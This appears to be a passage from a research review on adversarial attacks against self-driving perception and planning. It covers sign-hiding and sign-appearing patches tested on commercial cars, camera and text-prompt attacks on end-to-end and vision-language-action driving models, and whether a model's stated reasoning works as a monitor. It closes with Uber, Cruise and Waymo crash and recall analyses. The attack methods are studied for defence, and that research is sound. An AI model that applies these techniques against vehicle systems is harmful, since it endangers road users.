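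The result also does not extend to every kind of object. The team simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern that hides people from detectors. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version in about 82%.

All of these attacks assume an attacker who knows the car's detector in detail. The simulated car also relied only on its camera to see the sign or the pedestrian. Lidar could have detected the pedestrian, though it would have been less useful for reading the sign.

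### Four cars from the showroom

An attacker without access to a manufacturer's detector has to use a substitute model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this approach on four commercial car models. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers agreed with the companies not to reveal which.

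One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognized both. The researchers tried RP2, SIB and FTE on each of these five functions, computing every attack on two public detectors, for 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when it should have. The signs weren't on any map, so the cars could not have looked them up.

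Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. The two figures measure different things, since the original papers counted frames and this test counted signs missing from the dashboard, which matter more to a driver.

The remaining two combinations worked in all three runs. Both fooled the stop-sign function of the same car, but no attack fooled its speed limit function. One was RP2, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original paper. FTE had reached 89.8% and had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of these four. A high success rate on academic models apparently doesn't predict which real car an attack will fool.

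The 6.67% figure fairly summarizes how well these old attacks transfer. For an owner of the vulnerable car, though, it matters more that two of the six patterns hid a stop sign every time. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms, or may still be using an older model because cars take so long to develop. They could not check either explanation without access to the software.

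They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they count the sales of all five brands on the list, including the one they didn't test, and treat a single car model as representative of everything its brand sells.

### Cars that remember signs

While investigating why the attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory by its place on the road. The researchers call this spatial memorization. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there, and dropped it from memory only after passing the spot. Ordinary tracking, by contrast, typically keeps a vanished object for less than three seconds.

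Memory of this kind affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. A single good look at a real sign is enough for the car to remember it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If pᵢ is the probability that the attack succeeds at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

P(hiding) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ = ∏ pᵢ

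P(appearing) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ).

Suppose a car approaches a sign at 30 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, and the relevant stretch of road is 20 m long. The car covers it in about 1.5 seconds, which gives 30 frames. One attack makes the detector miss the sign in 70% of frames, and another makes it report a false sign in 5% of frames. The first attack's success rate per frame is 14 times higher, but its chance of hiding the sign in all 30 frames is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. The second attack's chance of causing at least one false report is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79.

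This calculation assumes that one frame is enough for the car to remember a sign. The experiments show only that one second is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore count memorization periods instead of frames. With a stretch of length d, speed v and a minimum memorization time t, there are m = d/(vt) periods. The choice of t changes the answer enormously:

| Time needed to remember a sign | Periods in 20 m at 30 mph | Hiding, 70% per period | Appearing, 5% per period |
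|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame) | 30 | 0.00002 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 s | 6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 s | 3 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 1 s | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that when both attacks have the same success rate per period, an appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed overall as a hiding attack. The gap is widest when that rate is 50%. Over five periods, a hiding attack then succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%.

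Real success rates vary with distance. If researchers measure rates f₁ to fₙ over n equal stretches of road, each stretch contains m/n periods, and the formulas become

P(hiding) = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

P(appearing) = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to the old attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second. Even for an attacker who knew the detector, RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. It was weakest between 5 and 10 m, where it worked in only 10% of frames. SIB's success rate at hiding fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, but the rate for its appearing version, which had looked about a third as effective, rose to 87.6%. When the attacker didn't know the detector, the gap between SIB's two versions was wider, at 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

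These figures probably understate the danger of hiding attacks for a car that brakes by itself. If the car recognizes a sign only when it is 5 m away, the formula still counts the attack as a failure, because the sign appears on the dashboard. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs 15 m to stop.

Spatial memorization also can't fully explain the results on the four cars. The car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that RP2 and SIB fooled did remember them. The cars' detectors may differ more than their memories do.

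The low test speed also makes the results harder to interpret. At 5 mph a car gets six times as many chances to recognize a sign as it does at 30 mph, so a car that memorizes signs should be harder to fool in a car park than on a road. But in Shen and colleagues' simulation, a car with only ordinary tracking was easier to fool at low speed, because driving slowly gave its tracker time to delete the sign. A test at one speed may therefore be a poor guide to the risk at another, and whether it overstates or understates that risk depends on software that outsiders can't inspect.

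### When the same error repeats

The formulas treat each moment as independent, which is implausible for a printed pattern. The ink, light and detector stay the same from one frame to the next, and the angle barely changes, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

Take the 70% miss rate again, but suppose it is an average over two kinds of approach. In half of them the light suits the pattern and the detector misses the sign in 99% of frames. In the other half it misses the sign in 41%. The average is still 70%. The chance of hiding the sign for all 30 frames is now

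½ × 0.99³⁰ + ½ × 0.41³⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which is more than 16,000 times the earlier result. Almost all of it comes from the approaches in good light. In the extreme case, where the pattern works either in every frame of an approach or in none, the chance is 0.70.

If 1,000 cars with the same software pass the sign every day, the calculation that assumes independence predicts that the sign will be hidden from one car about every 44 days, while the calculation with two kinds of approach predicts 370 cars a day.

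For appearing attacks, repetition can have the opposite effect. If a false sign shows up in 5% of frames because 5% of approaches suit it perfectly, the chance that the detector reports it at least once on a given approach drops from 0.79 to 0.05. But on the approaches that suit it, the detector reports the sign continuously, so the car is more likely to act on it.

There is some evidence that real attacks behave this way. In the tests on commercial cars, each of the 30 combinations either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Three runs are few, and attacks with very low or very high success rates would also produce this pattern, but moderate rates and independent runs would normally have given some mixed results. The earlier simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues randomly discarded detections at the average rate for each distance. It reproduced the difference between near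 and far but not long streaks of misses at the same distance, so it may have underestimated how often the published attacks would make a car lose the sign.

An attacker can also change the pattern during the attack. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead of the victim car displayed patterns and adjusted them in response to the victim's movements. In simulation, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The paper also demonstrated the attack on a physical platform.

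### False signs on production cars

A test on two production cars gave some support to the argument that appearing attacks should be easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign but that look more like graffiti or advertising to people. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought they were looking at a real sign.

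The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, with the pictures either in front of the car or off to the side. They moved the car away between runs to clear its memory of the location. The attack needed no access to the cars' software. In 97% of runs the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing, compared with a 6.67% success rate for hiding attacks. The cars, signs and attack methods all differed, so memory alone can't account for the gap.

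The passes by real cars did not measure braking, so Ma and colleagues tested it in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. Three older appearing attacks never did. The car's detector recognized at least some of them at close range, but too late to affect the car's decision. In a separate outdoor comparison, the new pattern fooled a detector from as far as 30 m, while one of the older ones worked only from about 15 m. One detection may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard, but the car brakes only if the detection comes early enough and lasts long enough for the planner to use it.

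The test covered two cars and two types of sign in sunny weather. Ma and colleagues withheld the brands while they disclosed the weakness to the companies. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only open-source models but also reports notifying Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. Wang, Xie and colleagues notified the makers of all four cars in their study, but they don't report whether the maker of the car that had missed the stop signs changed its software.

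## Are driving systems built as one network more or less exposed?

The evidence does not show whether a car driven by one large network is easier to fool than one driven by separate modules. Merging the modules removes places where a small error can grow, such as a tracker that assigns a path to a false object, but it also removes places where engineers could catch the error. Researchers have made both designs fail, and the closest thing to a direct comparison used different sensors for each design.

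### What changes when the modules disappear

An end-to-end driving model is a trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls without separately built modules. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), these systems are simpler because they have fewer components, but harder to interpret.

Transfuser, a research model, condenses camera images and lidar data into a list of 512 numbers. Another part of the network turns these numbers into waypoints, the points the car should pass through next, and a controller follows them. A modular system's object list has an entry for each pedestrian, but in Transfuser any information about a pedestrian is spread across the 512 numbers, so engineers can't simply look the pedestrian up.

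When a driving system produces a list of detected objects, engineers can write rules that compare each entry with the lidar data or reject a pedestrian moving at 80 km/h. After a crash, they can work out which stage failed. With an end-to-end model, they have only the images and the path, and a bad path could mean that the network misperceived the scene or that it perceived the scene correctly and chose badly.

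On the other hand, a modular planner receives only what the earlier stages pass on. If a detector discards a half-hidden cyclist because its confidence is slightly too low, the planner treats the space as free. An end-to-end network can use the same weak evidence to slow down a little. Engineers can also train the whole network to drive well despite bad input. For example, the model in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) learns to give less weight to the camera or the lidar when that sensor's data is corrupted. But training on common kinds of noise doesn't guarantee protection against a pattern an attacker designs later.

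Some models combine the two approaches. Interfuser is one large network, but along with waypoints it outputs information about traffic rules and a map of nearby objects, which gives engineers back part of the object list. A separate safety controller uses all three outputs to choose the final commands.

### Disturbing only the cameras

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser on a busy 1,130 m route in CARLA, a driving simulator. It altered the camera images, but not the data from other sensors, to imitate three attacks: blur from sound waves that shake a camera's image stabilizer, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and faint digital changes that add ghost objects. The attacker could not inspect either model or try out inputs on it.

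They measured the effect with CARLA's driving score,

DS = R × P.

R is the percentage of the route the car completes. P starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a penalty: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

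These are the results for blur:

| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100: no violations | 74.24: no violations, ran out of time |
| Every 11th | 36: 2 collisions | 70: 1 red light |
| Every 4th | 18: 3 collisions | 26.13: 1 collision, 1 red light, ran out of time |
| All | 0.13: 11 collisions, 3 red lights, got stuck | 1.47: 2 collisions, 1 red light, got stuck |

Continuous blur cut the scores by more than 99% and by 98%, even though the lidar still worked. Intermittent blur also caused crashes. Transfuser hit two vehicles when every 11th frame was blurred, which is roughly two of the simulator's 20 frames a second. The penalties also imply that both models hit a pedestrian when every fourth frame was blurred.

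The other attacks gave much less regular results. Adding ghost objects to every fourth frame lowered Transfuser's score to 1.1, but adding them to every frame lowered it only to 23.4. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine tests with coloured strips, better than its score without an attack. Sahu and colleagues note that one slightly different command can change the traffic the car meets later. The tests used one route and apparently one drive per setting, so chance could explain many of the differences.

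A low score doesn't always mean dangerous driving either. With the strongest strips in every frame, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 m and scored 0.26 without committing any violation. The score of 0.13, by contrast, involved 11 collisions.

Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. This is plausible, though the models differ in other ways. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

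The same team built a detector, also called AD², that works without access to the driving model's internal features. It checks whether images from three cameras with overlapping views are consistent with each other and with the previous frame, then labels them as normal or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best alternative, and took 0.16 ms per example.

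The detector achieved its perfect result on three attacks it had seen in training, and the attacker didn't know about the detector. Another method, trained only on normal images, partly distinguished the blurred images from normal ones but not the other two kinds. The test also included just 1,780 normal examples. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be about 1 in 600, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The researchers didn't connect the detector to the car to see if it prevented collisions. They suggest that an alarm could trigger a backup controller that parks the car, but leave this for future work.

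End-to-end models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on four of them using recorded drives. For one model, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Another model's collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%, but the paper doesn't describe it as robust, because digital changes to the images affected it badly. In one recorded drive, even a random pattern reached a 100% attack success rate against one model without changing its collision rate.

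### From simulation to a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested both designs on a Volkswagen Passat driven at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. A small end-to-end network steered using a camera, and a modular system drove using lidar. The researchers corrupted the live sensor data with effects such as blur, frost and missing lidar points. They compared the car's behavior with the errors the same effects had caused on recorded data.

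Results on the recordings poorly predicted how either design would drive. In the recordings, simulated raindrops changed the end-to-end model's steering about eight times as much as one image filter did. Yet the car finished the route with the heaviest raindrops, and with the strongest filter it hit something after covering 96% of the route.

For the modular system, randomly thinning out the lidar points removed 26% of detections, and the car still finished. Adding random spikes to the lidar data removed less than 4%, but the car failed at all three strengths. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed vehicles briefly disappearing from the detections during real runs, and suggest that this kept the planner from choosing a steady path. Evidently, a modular design doesn't guarantee that tracking will fill short gaps in detection.

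The two designs mostly failed in different ways. The end-to-end car often steered too much or too little, and some disturbances made its steering too erratic to start the run. The modular car mainly collided with obstacles. The results can't be attributed to architecture alone, because one car relied on a camera and the other on lidar. The end-to-end network was also tiny by current standards, with eight main layers. Still, the experiment supports one argument for end-to-end models, because retraining on corrupted images made the network more robust to real rain and glare without worsening its normal driving.

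A 99% drop in a simulator shows that a kind of failure is possible, but it can't be converted into a crash rate for production cars, which have different sensors and software, and some of which have separate emergency braking. The Passat results also show that artificial tests don't always exaggerate, because some disturbances that looked mild on recordings caused failures on the road.

The same gap affects the route hijacking in *Beyond Crash*, which worked against two end-to-end models in simulation and also in a physical test, but that test used only a small model car. The hijacked car keeps obeying traffic rules, so its driving looks normal to passengers. A separate check of its position against the planned route could still reveal the detour.

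### Text as a way in

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model, and it can state its reasoning in words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a prominent example, takes camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt as input (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). Its language model first writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle". A second network then starts with random noise and refines it step by step into accelerations and curves, which define the path. This network uses the language model's internal features for the images, the prompt and the explanation, so the explanation is only one of several influences on the path.

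The text prompt gives attackers an input that other driving systems don't have. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) altered only this text, changing capital letters, scrambling words or introducing typing errors while preserving the meaning. Their attacker could see the model's explanations and paths, but not its internal workings. In the closed-loop tests, the software garbled the text at random each time the model ran, without searching for effective errors.

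Attacks on the path succeeded in 72.0% of 50 simulated scenes with Alpamayo 1 and in 48.0% with the newer Alpamayo 1.5. To count as a success, the garbled text had to put the car at least half a metre further from its reference path than in a normal run, for at least four consecutive steps. Half a metre is often harmless within a lane, and the rates fall when the threshold rises:

| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
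|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

A 3 m deviation is nearly the width of a full lane, so the lower figures are still worrying. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions. But the simulator has some randomness, and subtracting the results of one normal run doesn't remove it. Comparing two normal runs would show how many "successes" occur without any attack.

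Clearly written malicious instructions had almost no effect. On recorded scenes, Alpamayo 1's average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 m with these instructions and 0.93 m with the neutral prompt. The model is apparently more sensitive to unfamiliar spelling than to malicious instructions. Part of the problem is therefore easy to fix. A simple program that corrected the text cut the success rate of attacks on the explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%.

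It is less clear how an attacker would garble the text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues argue that speech recognition and other language interfaces introduce such errors. But the prompt quoted in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) is a general instruction to act as a driving assistant and output a path, and no passenger would need to dictate that. Someone who can change it probably has access to the car's software and could do more harm in other ways. Navigation commands are a more realistic target. Garbling them increased Alpamayo 1.5's path error by more than 1 m in 12.4% of recorded scenes, with up to 100 attempts per scene.

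Driving models designed to follow spoken or written directions are more likely to obey a false one. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, gave two such models commands to ignore the navigation and turn the other way. On short routes in the CARLA simulator, the models' average driving scores fell from about 70 to about 37. Most of the loss came from not completing the planned route, and violations increased much less, so the cars' main failure was going the wrong way. On longer routes, the scores fell by only 4 and 14 points, and typing errors in the directions raised one model's score by 9, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

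Words on a placard or the side of a van could also reach a language-based model through its cameras. Teymoorianfard's and Hamid's teams didn't test this, because they changed only the text input. Ordinary visual patches also threaten these models. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that patches made for one driving model often work on others, especially if the models share an image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. Companies that build on the same public encoder may therefore share its weaknesses.

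### Can the stated reasoning serve as a warning?

A car that explains its driving decisions might reveal its own perception errors. If its explanation changes from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane since the road is clear" when fog rolls in, a monitor could raise an alarm. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this idea at NVIDIA on Alpamayo R1, also called Alpamayo 1. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images from 1,996 driving scenes, then compared the model's explanations and paths with those it produced for the clean images.

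The path deviated by 4.1 m on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so they are not distances on the road. The paper's formula, ‖T_clean − T_perturbed‖₂, takes the square root of the summed squared differences. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical difference per point of about 0.5 m when the explanation stayed the same and 2.7 m when it changed. The paper's 5 m threshold for an unsafe path corresponds to only about 0.6 m per point, although the paper describes it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

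A changed explanation worked best as an alarm under mild disturbances. With slight image noise, it caught 79% of the paths that exceeded the threshold and gave a false alarm for 4% of the others. With severe noise, it caught 63% and gave false alarms for 27%. The wording of the explanations did not help in judging reliability, because they described a lane as clear in equally confident terms when the images were corrupted.

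This alarm also needs a clean image of the same scene for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but they haven't tested this. In their experiment, the car's movements also didn't affect the next image.

A change in a driving model's stated reasoning may do little to change its path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the explanations of four models before they produced a path. For example, the rewrite could replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the way was clear. These changes moved the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which calls the reasoning "ornamental", inserted contradictory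 reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene, and Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly identical paths.

These findings are compatible with *Lost in Fog* if bad images disturb the explanation and the path separately. Part of the correlation could also be an artefact of how the software generates random numbers. Alpamayo's path starts from random noise, and if that noise comes from the same random sequence used to choose the words, a longer or shorter explanation will change the path even when perception is fine. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that path errors were 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote an explanation, but the extra computation may help more than the meaning of the words.

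A changed explanation may therefore be a useful sign of fog or a failing camera, which affect both the explanation and the path. It is much less useful against an attack that affects mainly the path. In the *ReasonBreak* experiments, the path sometimes deviated widely while the explanation changed little, so a monitor that checked only the words would have missed the deviation. Crash investigators have to allow for this too, because a log entry about a pedestrian doesn't prove that the car braked because of her.

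## What do crashes and recalls show about perception failures on the road?

In most of the failures described below, the car's sensors picked up the hazard and a later step mishandled it. The published accounts don't attribute any of these failures to an adversarial example.

A car can fail to sense an object, sense it but give it the wrong label or position, or recognize the hazard and respond badly. The distinction matters because a better camera won't help a car that recognizes floodwater, slows down and drives in anyway. Companies and investigators don't always publish enough information to tell which failure occurred, and some crashes involve more than one.

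### Tempe, 2018: the software kept changing its label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a record of what the car's software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

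Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 m away. From that speed it could have stopped in about 30 m of hard braking. Instead, the software's description of her kept changing:

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
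| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. So for more than four seconds, the software treated a woman as either stationary or moving with the traffic, while its sensors recorded her walking across the road. Zhang and colleagues later caused a similar loss of position history in their nuScenes experiment by changing a car's label to "motorcycle".

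The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The software placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than Uber's limits allowed, and the software treated either case as an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over, but it did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers.

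When the second was up, the car still could not avoid a crash within the limits. The software was not programmed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If braking had reached 7 m/s² instantly at 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. If braking had built up only as fast as the software allowed, the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph. The one-second delay made the crash worse, but most of the time available to brake had already passed while the system kept changing its label for her.

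Those estimates leave out the extra time a slower car gives a pedestrian to walk clear. Volvo simulated this with the car's own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

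The operator was the last safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, it restored the second operator and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a crash was unavoidable.

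The Tempe crash was only partly a failure of computer vision, though it is often cited as one. The forward camera's recordings show the woman only in the last two seconds or so, and lidar supplied every label after the first. The weak point was how the software handled an uncertain label, and a car with a better camera could have had the same weakness. That weakness had stayed hidden even though Uber's test fleet had driven the 11-mile route about 50,000 times.

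### San Francisco, 2023: the car misread its own collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and couldn't guarantee that the data was complete.

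Before the crash, the car's perception worked well. It identified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her as she crossed the car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether one might knock the other into it.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she was thrown over the Nissan, the Cruise car's software classified and tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to request full braking at that instant. After detecting something in the space ahead, it began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Earlier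 braking might have reduced the severity, but Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

The car's behavior after the impact is harder to excuse. Its collision detection system used recent tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the lidars it used detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact.

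Cruise had programmed a milder response to a side impact than to a frontal one. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software didn't classify its position as a proper place to stop. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

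*Lidar sees only a leg → the software places the pedestrian at the side → it records a side impact → it chooses to pull over → a map error makes it keep moving.*

Unlike in Tempe, the changing label made no difference at this last stage, because Cruise's software responded to all small objects as if they were pedestrians. The harm came from the software's error about the woman's position. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

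The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop. The software's perception of the scene did not trigger a stop for a person. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA, stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company's troubles grew because regulators learned about the dragging late. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video in their first meetings with officials but didn't point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably disrupted some of the showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Koopman (2024)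 reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24%.

That history is worth remembering when reading recall filings, because the manufacturer writes the account of what went wrong.

### What Waymo's recalls were about

A robotaxi recall rarely means taking cars off the road. The company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it with a software update, sometimes before it files the recall. Waymo has filed at least six since May 2025, and they show quite different failures:

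| Year | What the cars did | Cars covered | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Detection |
| 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Response, after stopping or slowing correctly |
| 2026 | Drove into a flooded road | 3,791 | Response, after detecting water |
| 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both |
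| 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not clear from public accounts |
| 2026 | Drove off after an officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | Memory of the signal |

The numbers count cars with the affected software, and most of those cars never had an incident.

Waymo vehicles' collisions with gates and chains are the clearest example of a perception failure. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA's broader investigation into collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects cited 16 reports, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. Nobody was injured. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it fills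 few pixels and returns few laser points, and lidar did not prevent these crashes.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

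Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain detections because it gives the sensors time to collect more data, but it doesn't make deep water easier to cross. The car detected the flood, though the filing doesn't give the software's confidence about the water or its depth, so perception may still have played a part.

Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off such roads when flooding was likely. A month later, two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive, works only if the company can tell in time that a road no longer meets those conditions.

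The same article covers a Waymo car that appeared to run a red light in Dallas. Waymo said the light was "heavily dimmed". If the dimming was the cause, the car failed to read a faulty signal, but no investigator has published a finding.

In the officer case, a Waymo car did not keep obeying a police officer's hand signal once the officer was out of sight. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on a car enthusiasts' site, gives the most detailed account. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms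 the outline and reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

The car had perceived the officer and responded correctly. But the software apparently didn't retain her instruction to wait, which still applied after she was out of sight. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars and found that three kept a traffic sign in memory after it had disappeared. An officer's instructions are harder to handle this way because, unlike a sign's, they change often.

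### School buses, and a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while children could still be crossing.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until 20 August, when Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

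*The car recognizes the bus → it stops → the predictor makes the bus seem blocked → the rule about priority vehicles outweighs the rule about waiting → the car drives on.*

Neither trying not to block a bus nor changing the predictor, presumably to improve it, was obviously dangerous on its own. The failure came from combining them, so it is hard to find by testing perception alone. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

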